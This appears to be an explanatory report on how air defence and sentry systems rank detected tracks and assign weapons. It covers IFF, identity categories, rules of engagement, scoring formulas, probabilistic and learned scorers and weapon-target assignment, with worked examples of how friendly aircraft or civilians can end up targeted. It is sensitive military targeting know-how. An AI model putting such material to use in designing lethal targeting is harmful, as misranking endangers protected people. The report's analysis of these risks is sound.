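# Automated threat ranking in sentry and targeting systems, and the risk to targets they may not attack

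## What is a threat table, and what is an unauthorized target?

A threat table is a list of the objects that an air defence or sentry system has detected, with the most urgent at the top. Warships with the American Aegis combat system, Patriot missile batteries, the fast-firing guns that ships use against incoming missiles and some sentry guns use such a list or something similar. Targeting software applies the same idea to buildings and people on the ground. The computer reorders the list as new data arrive, and weapons and the crew's attention go first to the objects at the top. The danger is that the top object may be something the force has no permission to attack, such as a friendly fighter, an airliner or a hospital.

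### From a radar contact to a line in the table

In an invented example, a warship's radar picks up an echo 90 km away. One echo gives only a position. When echoes from later sweeps fit a single path, the software opens a track, its running record of one detected object. The track holds position, speed and heading, and later a classification and an identity. Here the object is flying straight at the ship at 230 metres a second, so it would arrive in about six and a half minutes.

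A track is the software's record of an object, and that record can be wrong. If two aircraft pass close together, the software may swap their tracks, so that what the crew had learned about one aircraft is recorded under the other.

Classification is the system's estimate of what kind of object the track is. A speed of 230 metres a second at 9,000 metres fits a jet, while the same speed just above the waves would suggest a cruise missile. Identity is whose side the object is on. In the 1980s both the United States and Iran flew F-14 fighters, so a crew could classify one correctly and still not know whether it was a threat.

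The next step, threat evaluation, scores each track by the danger it poses to whatever the force is defending. Formulas differ between systems, but they usually use distance, closing speed, time to arrival, classification and identity. The result for the invented ship might look like this.

| Rank | Track | Classification | Identity | Distance | Time to reach the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7012 | Cruise missile | Hostile | 25 km | 100 seconds |
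| 2 | 7009 | Jet aircraft | Unknown | 90 km | 6.5 minutes |
| 3 | 7004 | Small drone | Suspect | 40 km | 13 minutes |
| 4 | 7001 | Airliner | Neutral | 60 km | Flying away |

The new contact, track 7009, is ranked second, but its rank gives nobody permission to shoot at it. The US doctrine for air defence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), splits that permission into separate authorities. One officer may have the authority to assign an identity. Another may have "commit" authority, which allows a unit to prepare, for instance by pointing a battery's radar at the track. Firing also requires engagement authority, and the doctrine treats the decision to fire as separate even when one unit holds both authorities. Weapon-target assignment, the choice of which weapon fires at which track and when, may run in the computer throughout. Track 7012 is a hundred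 seconds away, so there is very little time for all of this.

### Identity, and what a silent transponder means

Operators in NATO forces and many others usually sort tracks into seven identities:

- pending: nobody has evaluated the track yet
- unknown: someone has evaluated it, and the evidence does not settle the matter
- assumed friend: its behaviour or origin suggests a friend, without confirmation
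- friend
- neutral: it neither supports nor opposes the force, like most airliners
- suspect: its behaviour, type or origin suggests a possible enemy
- hostile: it has met the force's criteria for an enemy

Each identity has its own symbol on the operator's screen. According to NATO's standard for military symbols, *APP-6A*, the air and sea symbols come largely from the displays of American warships and data links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give a shorter list of examples (friendly, hostile, unknown, neutral) and leave the criteria and meaning of each label to the commander's air defence plan. "Hostile" may therefore mean somewhat different things in different operations or phases of a war.

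Crews identify objects in two broad ways. Positive identification uses physical evidence, such as a pilot's view of the object, its radar emissions, a coded reply, or its point of origin. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 congressional study of friendly fire, gives the example of a fighter that long-range surveillance has followed since it left an enemy airfield. Procedural identification depends on whether an aircraft follows agreed rules. One that keeps to the agreed route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. A damaged friendly aircraft taking the shortest way home could be misidentified this way.

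The best-known positive method is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator, usually working alongside a radar, sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. In early versions, any properly formed query triggered a reply, so an enemy could send queries and use the replies to locate the aircraft. Later military versions, including NATO's current Mode 5, encrypt the exchange. Civil aircraft use a related, unencrypted system in which the transponder returns a four-digit number assigned by air traffic control and often the aircraft's altitude. Military aircraft can also send this kind of reply, so a civil code is evidence, but not proof, that an aircraft is civilian.

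A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed or hold the wrong code, the pilot may have switched it off under orders, and a light aircraft may never have carried one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that many of the small drones that US and allied forces fly have no IFF and look the same as enemy ones. Suppose 20 military aircraft are in the area, 19 of them friendly, and each friendly transponder answers 95 per cent of the time. On average, about one friendly aircraft will be silent, along with the one enemy. If a crew knows only that a track gave no reply, the odds that it is hostile are roughly even.

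What happens to a silent track depends on the orders in force. Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the strictest case in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article on the naval history blog Station HYPO. When a carrier group is under air attack, its escorts have orders to engage anything "not positively identified as friendly". The ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch, and a valid reply blocks the shot, but this safeguard works only if the reply arrives. Eyer was writing about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024. By his account, written before the Navy had finished its inquiry, software faults on the ship were delaying some of the replies.

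Combat identification is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's term for characterizing a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. They reissued the doctrine in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only one change to the definition, from "attaining" to "achieving". ALSSA's manual for crews, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), also covers combat identification, but some of its appendices are on a classified network. Outsiders can read how the process works, but seldom the exact criteria a force applies on a given day.

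### What the force may not attack

Whether a force may shoot at a target depends on the force's rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom it may use weapons, and not on the target's identity alone. A fighter that is certainly hostile can still be off limits because it is across a border or because the rules forbid firing at aircraft beyond visual range. Civilian aircraft may use an international air corridor until the proper authority closes it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff extend this to civilian aircraft that an adversary operates. The force therefore may not attack an enemy country's airliner, even though it is not a friend.

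Commanders also mark protection on the map, through airspace orders that can set out safe routes, restricted areas and no-fire areas. For targets on the ground, staffs keep a no-strike list of places and objects that the force may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. The list works for fixed sites but does not cover aircraft in flight. Leaving a building off the list does not make it lawful to bomb, because the law of war protects civilian buildings whether or not anyone has listed them. Protection can also change. A soldier who surrenders gains it, and a school can lose it if troops use it as a firing position.

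An unauthorized target is a person or object that the force has no permission to attack. The phrase can also be read, especially around sentry guns, as someone who has no permission to be there, such as a man climbing the fence of an air base. This report calls that man an intruder and uses "unauthorized target" only in the first sense. A child who wanders into a closed border zone is both an intruder and an unauthorized target, so it is a mistake for a gun to treat every intruder as a target it may attack.

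The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses a related term, "unintended engagement", which it defines as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Most accidents involve both an unintended engagement and an unauthorized target, but a deliberate attack on a protected building involves only an unauthorized target.

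### Two opposite errors

A system that ranks and engages tracks can lead the force to fire at an unauthorized target. It can also rank a real attacker too low, so that the defenders respond late or never. This can happen even when the threat table correctly lists the attacker as an enemy, because the weapons may go to tracks with higher scores.

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other, because some harmless tracks look dangerous and some attackers look harmless. Suppose every track gets a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the evidence points to an attack. The scores of harmless tracks average 30 and those of attackers average 70, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. A crew that fires at everything above 50 will fire at about 9 per cent of the harmless tracks and let about 9 per cent of the attackers through. If it lowers the threshold to 40, it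 will let only about 2 per cent of the attackers through but fire at 25 per cent of the harmless tracks.

The numbers of harmless tracks and attackers matter as much as the percentages. With 100 harmless tracks and two attackers in the area, lowering the line from 50 to 40 adds about 16 wrongful shots and stops one more attacker in roughly every seven such encounters. Real identification separates friend from enemy far better than these made-up curves do, but lowering the line still stops more attackers at the risk of more wrongful shots, and this tradeoff is worst where civilian traffic is heavy.

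Commanders move this line openly by setting what US and NATO forces call the weapons control status. Under "weapons tight" a crew may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, so a single order exposes every unknown track to attack. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that against many simultaneous attacks, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and run a higher risk of friendly fire so that no "leaker", an attacker that gets past the defence, reaches its target. The Department of Defense similarly says that minimizing failures in autonomous functions means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets".

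Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence. A second sensor, a repeated query or another minute of watching separates the two groups of scores further. But defenders often lack time, and a system that fires sooner usually fires on less evidence, even if its threshold hasn't changed.

Some shortcuts make both errors more likely. In formation assessment, a crew assigns one aircraft's identity to others flying close by, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "guilt by association". The crew then treats a friend near an enemy as a target, or an enemy near a friend as safe. The Joint Chiefs also warn that the automatic identification functions on Aegis ships and Patriot batteries, which save time when the sky is crowded, can cause friendly fire, attacks on civilians or "inadvertent protection for the enemy". One error can also lead to the other, because a crew that fires a missile at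 a friendly aircraft has one fewer for the next attacker.

### Three degrees of autonomy

How much a wrong ranking matters depends on what checks come between the threat table and the decision to fire. The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator watches and can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, semi-autonomous weapons roughly match what academics call a human "in the loop", and operator-supervised weapons come closest to a human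 "on the loop".

A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous when software does nearly all the work of a threat table. The Department of Defense allows the software to find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator must select specific targets or a specific target group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than every aircraft of a given model. A crew that sets a battery to engage anything in one category has let the software select the targets, however closely the crew watches the screen.

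The same hardware can fall on either side of the line. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, which the American company Anduril has marketed as needing only a supervisor, though its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS argue that, since the test concerns the human's role, it should also cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons to them. This would bring some ranking software under the weapons directive in its own right. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still in use.

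## How does a defence system score and rank what it detects?

Threat evaluation gives each track a score, and sorting the tracks by score produces the threat table. Most published methods are meant to estimate whether the object could do serious damage and whether it is trying to. Roux and van Vuuren call these capability and intent in their 2007 review, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*. They consider capability fairly easy to judge. Intent is harder, because it exists only in the mind of a pilot or commander, and the evidence for it may be spread over a large area and a long time.

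A very simple score multiplies three numbers:

score = probability that the track is hostile × lethality × urgency

Lethality runs from 0 to 1 and represents the damage the object could do if it attacked. Urgency is 60 divided by the seconds until the object could arrive, capped at 1, so anything a minute or less away counts as fully urgent. The formula is illustrative, but published methods use similar factors. Suppose a base has three tracks on its screen, all flying towards it.

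| Track | Distance | Speed | Time to arrive | Probability hostile | Lethality | Urgency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drone | 9 km | 50 m/s | 180 s | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| B: missile | 30 km | 300 m/s | 100 s | 0.95 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| C: returning friendly jet | 24 km | 240 m/s | 100 s | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The missile ranks first, then the drone, then the jet. The jet has a lethality of 1 because its weapons could wreck the base, even though its pilot does not want to use them.

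Other sensible rules give different orders. Ranking by distance puts the drone first, the friendly jet second and the missile last. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) describes "closest threat first" as typical of older rule-based air defences, and time to impact as another way to measure closeness. Ranking by time ties the missile and the jet at 100 seconds, ahead of the drone. Only the probability of being hostile then separates the jet from the missile, and the jet's probability would change if it stopped answering IFF queries.

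### The cues

Researchers call the inputs to a score cues. Some cues describe how an object is moving relative to the defended asset, meaning the ship, base or building under protection. Software calculates these from the track's position, speed and course.

The closest point of approach is the point on an object's present course where it will be nearest to the asset. Suppose an aircraft is 50 km from a ship, flying at 250 metres a second on a course that will pass 14 km from it. The aircraft will reach its closest point after 48 km, which takes 192 seconds. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for the Australian defence department's research arm, adds the 56 seconds it would take to turn there and fly straight at the ship, giving a "time before hit" of 248 seconds. If the aircraft turned towards the ship now, it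 would arrive in about 200 seconds. Which figure goes into the score depends on how pessimistic the designer wants to be.

The accuracy of these derived cues depends on the radar. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) gives figures for a typical medium-range search radar, which updates every 2 to 4 seconds and measures direction to within 0.1 to 0.5 degrees. At 50 km, an error of half a degree shifts the measured position more than 400 metres sideways, while the aircraft described above covers only 1,000 metres between 4-second updates. Its apparent heading from two sweeps alone could therefore be wrong by more than 20 degrees. Tracking software smooths out this error over many sweeps, but it then reacts later to a real turn.

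Other cues help show what the aircraft is and what it is doing. Altitude matters because airliners cruise high and many attackers come in low. A descent towards the asset counts as more threatening than a steady cruise. An aircraft inside a published air corridor is more likely to be civilian. The IFF reply, or the lack of one, also counts. Electronic emissions can reveal what type of radar the aircraft carries, and emissions from a fire-control radar, which aims weapons, suggest that the crew may be about to shoot.

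A defence system can't tell a friend coming home from an enemy coming to attack by movement alone. Çöçelli and Arkın (2017), of the Turkish manufacturer Aselsan, describe a scoring program for small naval vessels that have no IFF equipment and no sensor for radar emissions in *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data*. The program scores an air track's speed, distance, heading, manoeuvres and time before hit, each relative to a maximum, and adds the results with different weights. In one simulation, an aircraft heading for the ship scored about 0.8 out of 1, and its score fell close to 0 as it turned and flew away. Track C would score much like an enemy jet on the same path.

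The program also sorts tracks into threats and non-threats by Bayes' rule, which revises a probability as evidence arrives. Each update starts from the previous probability, so the probability tends to settle near 0 or 1 and then change slowly. In one simulation, a surface vessel kept its "threat" mark for a while after it had turned away. Çöçelli and Arkın think this reasonable, since the danger might not be over. The same lag means that a harmless track that once looked dangerous keeps the mark for some time.

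### Flags and fixed formulas

Roux and van Vuuren published a detailed design for a ground-based battery in 2008, in work partly funded by South Africa's defence department. They propose running several kinds of model side by side, from crude ones that need little information to a probability model that needs a lot.

The simplest models are flags, which are either on or off. Some flags compare an aircraft with its own past behaviour. If its speed has averaged 220 metres a second with a standard deviation of 5, and the operator has set a band of three standard deviations, the flag comes on below 205 or above 235. Others follow fixed rules and come on when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone, leaves a safety lane, starts jamming, or is given a new hostility classification or aircraft type. Flags draw the operator's attention to an aircraft but can't rank two flagged aircraft. They work without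 any knowledge of the enemy's weapons or tactics.

The next type of method uses fixed formulas to give every pair of aircraft and asset a threat value between 0 and 1. One formula uses the time the aircraft would take to reach the asset, assuming it either holds its present course or turns towards the asset as sharply as it can. Another takes the cosine of the angle between the aircraft's course and the direct line to the asset, so an aircraft flying straight at the asset gets 1, one 60 degrees off gets 0.5, and one flying away gets 0. A third uses the distance at which the aircraft will pass the asset.

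A ship's system usually defends only the ship, so one value per track is enough. A ground battery may defend several sites, and the values then need combining. Roux and van Vuuren give each asset a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1, and take a weighted sum:

threat of aircraft *j* = V₁T*j*₁ + V₂T*j*₂ + V₃T*j*₃ + …

V₁ is the priority of the first asset, and T*j*₁ is the threat that aircraft *j* poses to it. Suppose a battery defends a command post (priority 0.5), a radar (0.3) and a fuel depot (0.2).

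| Aircraft | Threat to command post | Threat to radar | Threat to fuel depot | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, diving on the depot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Y, loitering between the sites | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Aircraft Y ranks higher, although X is about to bomb something. Using only each aircraft's largest weighted value would give X 0.2 and Y 0.15, reversing the order. Neither rule is wrong in general. The sum favours aircraft that could attack several assets, and the maximum favours aircraft that have clearly chosen one. The choice of rule, made long before the battle, can therefore put a real attacker lower in the list even when every sensor works and every classification is correct.

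Each formula produces its own ranked list. The operator can see the lists separately or have the software merge them, for example by weighted averaging, and can also switch individual models off. Roux and van Vuuren expect the operator to confirm or order every engagement. They advise developers not to try to replace the operator, partly because they think it can't be done and partly because such a product would be hard to sell.

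### Probabilities

The most demanding model in their design estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy a particular asset within a given time. For each combination of aircraft type, weapon and attack technique that the enemy might use, it multiplies the probability that the aircraft attacks, the probability that the weapon hits if the aircraft attacks, and the probability that a hit destroys the asset. It then weights each product by how likely that combination is and adds up the results.

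The software estimates the probability of an attack by comparing the aircraft's movements with known attack profiles. A bombing run might consist of an approach, a climb or other manoeuvre, a steadying and aiming stage, and weapon release. If an aircraft's height, speed and course match the aiming stage of a profile, the software assigns a high probability that it will attack within seconds.

Identity enters as a multiplier. Roux and van Vuuren treat the chance that a friendly aircraft destroys one of its own side's assets as practically zero, so the whole estimate reduces to

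P(destroyed) ≈ P(destroyed, if the aircraft is hostile) × P(hostile)

The three-track example has the same structure. The missile and the jet would both score 0.6 if they were certainly hostile, and multiplying by their probabilities of being hostile, 0.95 and 0.05, gives 0.57 and 0.03. The method's weakness is that it needs information about the enemy's weapons, hit rates and attack profiles, which the enemy hides. Where this is missing, Roux and van Vuuren fall back on expert opinion and intelligence reports.

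A Bayesian network is a more flexible way to organise such probabilities. It is a diagram in which each uncertain fact depends on certain others, with a table of probabilities for each dependence. Hammond's small example has three facts: whether the target is capable of an attack, whether it has hostile intent, and whether it is a threat. The target is capable with probability 0.9. A capable target is hostile with probability 0.7, and an incapable one with probability 0.2. A target that is both is certainly a threat. One that is hostile but incapable is a threat with probability 0.2, and one that is capable but not hostile with probability 0.1. Adding up the cases:

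(0.9 × 0.7 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.661

Hammond objects that Bayesian networks can't distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. A probability of 0.5 might mean that good evidence points equally both ways, or that there is no evidence. Evidential networks, which use Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory, separate the two cases by letting some belief stay uncommitted.

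One rule that Hammond reports covers targets that don't answer an IFF query. The network puts the confidence that such a target isn't a friend at only 10 to 30 per cent, assigning 0.1 of belief to "not a friend" and 0.7 to "friend", and leaving 0.2 uncommitted. In the earlier example of 19 friendly aircraft and one enemy, a silent target was roughly as likely to be an enemy as a friend, so no single figure can be right for every mix of aircraft.

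Uncommitted belief complicates ranking, because sorting needs one number per track. The usual conversion splits the uncommitted part equally among the possibilities. The silent target's uncommitted 0.2 becomes 0.1 for friend and 0.1 for not friend, which brings its probability of not being a friend to 0.2, the same figure Hammond uses for a rough Bayesian version of the rule. When he ran a full network with no information about the target, each of its 11 threat levels came out at 9 per cent. A crew that sees only the converted number can't tell total ignorance from an even spread of evidence. Tracking uncommitted belief helps only if the crew can see it too, or if it affects how the software combines evidence before the conversion.

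The rule used to combine classifier outputs can greatly affect the result. Suppose one classifier assigns a belief of 0.9 to "airliner" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, while another assigns 0.8 to "bomber" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Dempster's original rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, which gives about 0.64 for airliner, 0.29 for bomber and 0.07 uncommitted. A later rule by Ronald Yager moves the contradictory part into the uncommitted share instead, which gives 0.18 for airliner, 0.08 for bomber and 0.74 uncommitted. Dempster's result looks like a fairly confident identification of an airliner, while Yager's indicates that more evidence is needed.

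### Adding identity or multiplying by it

The threat network that Hammond takes from earlier work by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues adds identity to the threat score, whereas Roux and van Vuuren use it as a multiplier. The network's threat level is a sum that runs from 0 to 10. Evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures, a hostile political climate and not being a friend add one point each, an active fire-control radar adds two, and capability adds up to four.

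A friendly jet in a wartime dogfight, manoeuvring hard with its radar on and releasing decoys, could score 9. An enemy bomber with the same capability, flying straight and quietly towards the ship, would score 6. Because the formula adds its factors, a very low probability of being hostile removes only one point, whereas it would lower the whole score if the factors were multiplied.

The difference matters only if friendly tracks reach the scoring stage. Roux and van Vuuren's 2007 review defines threats as aircraft that another system has already classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown, so a recognised friend never gets a score. This is safer for friendly aircraft as long as the earlier classification is right, but one misclassified as unknown is scored on its movements.

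Hammond's revised model includes a term for firing constraints, such as bad weather or the risk of hitting nearby friendly forces. He means the term to lower a track's priority, but his formula adds it, and his table gives the highest value to "highest firing constraints". A programmer who followed both literally would raise a track's priority because friendly forces were close to it.

### How experienced officers weigh the cues

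The best public evidence on human ranking comes from studies for the US Navy in the years around 2000. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), summarise research with officers and sailors who had on average three and a half years at sea in air defence roles on Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, but people typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. Six stood out, in this order:

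1. Origin, the country the aircraft probably came from
2. IFF reply
3. Intelligence reports
4. Altitude
5. Proximity to an air corridor
6. Electronic emissions

The six do not include speed, distance or closest point of approach, which dominate the simple formulas. The crews seem to have tried to work out what the aircraft was before considering how soon it would arrive.

They appeared to do this by picking a template, such as "airliner" or "military jet", with an expected range for each cue and a starting threat level. Data that fitted the template kept the threat level low, and unexpected data changed it. On a scale of 1 to 7, a speed of 250 knots near a coast added 0.2 to the threat level and 500 knots added 1.8. An airliner cruises at nearly 500 knots, so speed is of little use without the other cues.

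Participants didn't switch templates when the data conflicted with the one they had chosen. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, they offered an explanation that reconciled the data with the template. An early wrong guess about the type of aircraft could therefore persist despite quite a lot of contrary evidence. A single surprising value in one of the six main cues could still change the rating, whatever the overall pattern.

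Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm that imitates this process. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, so the two sets shared about half of their variation. The reported significance level implies that the comparison rested on only about ten data points. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the ratings are right, since experts may share a mistake. Air defence officers who commented on the proposed display preferred the words high, medium and low to a numerical score, because they thought a number suggested more precision than the judgement had. The display also lists the evidence for and against each rating, to discourage people from relying on the first few cues.

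The analytic hierarchy process is a common way to build expert opinion into a formula. Experts compare factors two at a time, and software turns their answers into weights. *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) applies it to air defence in simulation. The result depends on which experts are asked. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026), 38 experts ranked 20 types of target that appeared at the same time, and their answers varied widely.

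### What learned scorers change

Taşdemir and Atan responded to this disagreement by training a neural network on averaged threat scores. They collected 223 targets, with their threat scores, from 56 published studies and described each target by 26 criteria. The studies supplied only 1,552 of the 5,798 values this required, so they estimated the other 4,246, almost three quarters, from similar targets. On targets held back from training, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the intended scores.

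The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the intended score was itself a mixture of the published score and a weighted sum of the same 26 criteria, so the network was partly relearning a sum of its own inputs. It had no combat outcomes to learn from. The weights in the sum came from how often researchers had used each criterion, which reflects habit and convenience. Distance appeared in 49 studies and speed in 48, while IFF appeared in 17 and flight plans in 8. As a result, changing IFF status from one extreme to the other can move the weighted sum by less than 0.05, compared with 0.13 for distance, even though the Navy crews had ranked IFF second.

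The scheme also gives a target a higher uncertainty value, and therefore a higher threat score, when fewer criteria have been observed for it, so that a faint or stealthy attacker isn't overlooked. The same rule raises the scores of harmless targets that are hard to identify, such as a light aircraft with no transponder and no flight plan, though it adds only about 0.02 at most to the weighted sum. Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that the network is a black box and that they haven't tested it fully on noisy real-time combat data, but they suggest that air defences could use the scores to prioritise automatic engagements.

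Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, replaces the formula with a program that learns by trial and error. In his simulation, 50 attacking drones fly at three protected zones, and the program chooses which drone each of four guns should aim at. It trains over 80 million steps and is penalised only for damage, calculated as the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone it hits. Across hundreds of simulated attacks, the trained program let through less damage on average than a hand-written rule.

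Every drone in the simulation is hostile, so training never penalises the program for choosing something it shouldn't shoot at. That is a fair simplification for studying a swarm, but it would not teach the program to leave a friendly drone alone. That protection would have to come from whatever system decides which tracks the program receives.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system that handles uncertainty more carefully, designed for a combat aircraft that has to judge other aircraft quickly. Several classifiers use short stretches of movement and radar data to assign degrees of belief to eight target types. When the classifiers contradict each other, the software moves the disputed belief to a set of candidate types, much as in the airliner and bomber example, so that the pilot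 sees an uncertain answer instead of a wrong one. Rules then label the target hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. If new evidence differs too sharply from the old, the software starts over, because a pilot's intent can change.

Accuracy was 88 per cent for type and 93 per cent for intent, on a dataset the authors generated themselves. If the errors were spread evenly, 7 out of every 100 airliners would get the wrong intent label, though nobody knows whether accuracy on simulated data carries over to real traffic.

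Simple software errors can also distort a score that combines several detectors. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes one in a drone-detection system. Given background noise, the system's three trained detectors all reported "no drone", but the combined threat score was 0.68. The software had treated each detector's confidence in its answer as confidence that a drone was present, so the score rose as the detectors became more certain that there was no drone. The developers found and corrected the error, which was easy to spot because the right answer was obvious. With a real, ambiguous track, it would not be.

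### What is public and what is secret

The cues, the general formulas and much research code are public, but the settings of fielded systems mostly are not. Roux and van Vuuren's review attributes this to the cost of developing such systems, whose inner workings are typically secret. Hammond says that combat systems commonly follow military doctrine and in many cases use if-then rules, which fits Starý and colleagues' account of older air defences. None of these works gives the weights or thresholds of a named system in service. The Navy research describes how Aegis crews judged aircraft, but not how the Aegis software ranks them.

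Secrecy also limits the research. Starý and colleagues use generic, unclassified values for missiles and drones, and say that their checks test the program's logic, not whether it matches real firings. Their simulation gives a small drone a threat coefficient of 0.2 and a cruise missile 0.75, and anyone can change these values. Bhutia and colleagues found no common public dataset for judging an aircraft's intent. Earlier groups had each built their own, with different features and definitions of intent, so their accuracy figures can't be compared.

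An outsider can therefore work out how a published formula would order tracks A, B and C, but not how a Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser would order them, or how often either would rank the jet above the drone. Accident investigations are the main exception, because they sometimes publish what the system displayed about one aircraft.

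## How does the ranking become a firing order, and why does it keep changing?

Firing one interceptor at each track in threat-table order can waste shots, because a second shot at the top track may be worth more than a first shot at the next one. Weapon-target assignment therefore must also determine how many interceptors each track gets.

### The assignment formula

The standard version of the problem gives every threat a value, and every pairing of a weapon with a threat a kill probability, which is the chance that one shot destroys that threat. If a shot has a kill probability of 0.7, the threat survives it with probability 0.3, and survives two such shots with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The computer looks for the assignment that makes this total as small as possible:

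total = sum over all threats of value × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Each weapon sent at that threat has its own bracket, where p is that weapon's kill probability. A threat that nobody fires at adds its full value to the total.

Suppose the base uses the threat scores of tracks A, B and C as their values and has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7 against any of the three. The table shows how much each additional interceptor would reduce the total.

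| Track | Value | First interceptor | Second interceptor | Third interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: missile | 0.57 | 0.399 | 0.120 | 0.036 |
| A: drone | 0.12 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| C: returning friendly jet | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The first interceptor goes to the missile. The second would reduce the total by 0.12 if fired at the missile, 0.08 at the drone and 0.02 at the jet, so it also goes to the missile. This leaves a total of 0.20, compared with 0.24 if the base fired one interceptor at the missile and one at the drone. The drone gets no interceptor, even though it is second in the threat table.

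If the base had more interceptors, the third would go to the drone, the fourth to the missile, the fifth to the drone and the sixth to the friendly jet. The jet's value is low but not zero, so shooting it down still reduces the total, and the formula has no term for the loss of a friendly pilot. A base with only two interceptors would run out before reaching the jet, but a base with six or more that followed the formula literally would fire at the jet unless a separate rule took it off the list.

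Many versions add a cost for each weapon. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) describes one that adds the cost of the weapons to the surviving value of the threats. If each interceptor cost 0.03 on the scale used here, the base would stop after four and leave the jet alone. But the cost is meant to save interceptors, and it protects the jet only while the jet's score is low. If the jet's probability of being hostile rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the first shot at it would be worth 0.21, seven times the cost of the interceptor.

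Norkin also lets the designer set a minimum kill probability for particular targets, since some need to be stopped with near certainty. A 99 per cent minimum for the missile requires four interceptors, because three leave it a 2.7 per cent chance of surviving. A base with four would fire them all at the missile, whereas the plain formula would have kept one for the drone. A base with two couldn't meet the minimum.

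### Why the best answer is hard to find

The target-assignment problem dates from the 1950s. Merrill Flood suggested a model for it at a conference in Princeton in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter to the editor of *Operations Research*. In *A Target-Assignment Problem*, Manne (1958) showed that linear programming, a standard technique for optimising simple sums, would ordinarily come close to the right answer even though the formula multiplies probabilities.

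When every interceptor is the same, an easy "greedy" method finds the best assignment, as Kline (2018) notes in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. The computer gives each interceptor in turn to whichever threat it would reduce most, as in the table above.

The greedy method can fail badly when the weapons differ. Suppose a ship has one interceptor missile and one gun, and faces a cruise missile with a value of 1 and an aircraft with a value of 0.9. The interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8 against either target. The gun has a kill probability of 0.7 against the cruise missile but only 0.1 against the more distant aircraft. The greedy method first assigns the interceptor to the cruise missile, because that gives the biggest single gain (0.8), and then assigns the gun to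 the cruise missile as well. The expected surviving value is 0.96, of which the aircraft accounts for 0.9. Using the interceptor on the aircraft and the gun on the cruise missile would cut this to 0.48.

Finding the best assignment of weapons to threats every time is hard. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method always finds the best assignment in a manageable time as the numbers grow. If ten different weapons each fire at one of ten threats, there are ten billion possible assignments, and with 20 weapons and 20 threats there are about 10²⁶. Good software can rule out most of these without checking each one, but it has little time. Kline counts a method as "real-time" only if it produces an answer between a missile's launch and its impact, and most researchers look for methods that find a nearly optimal assignment soon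 enough to use.

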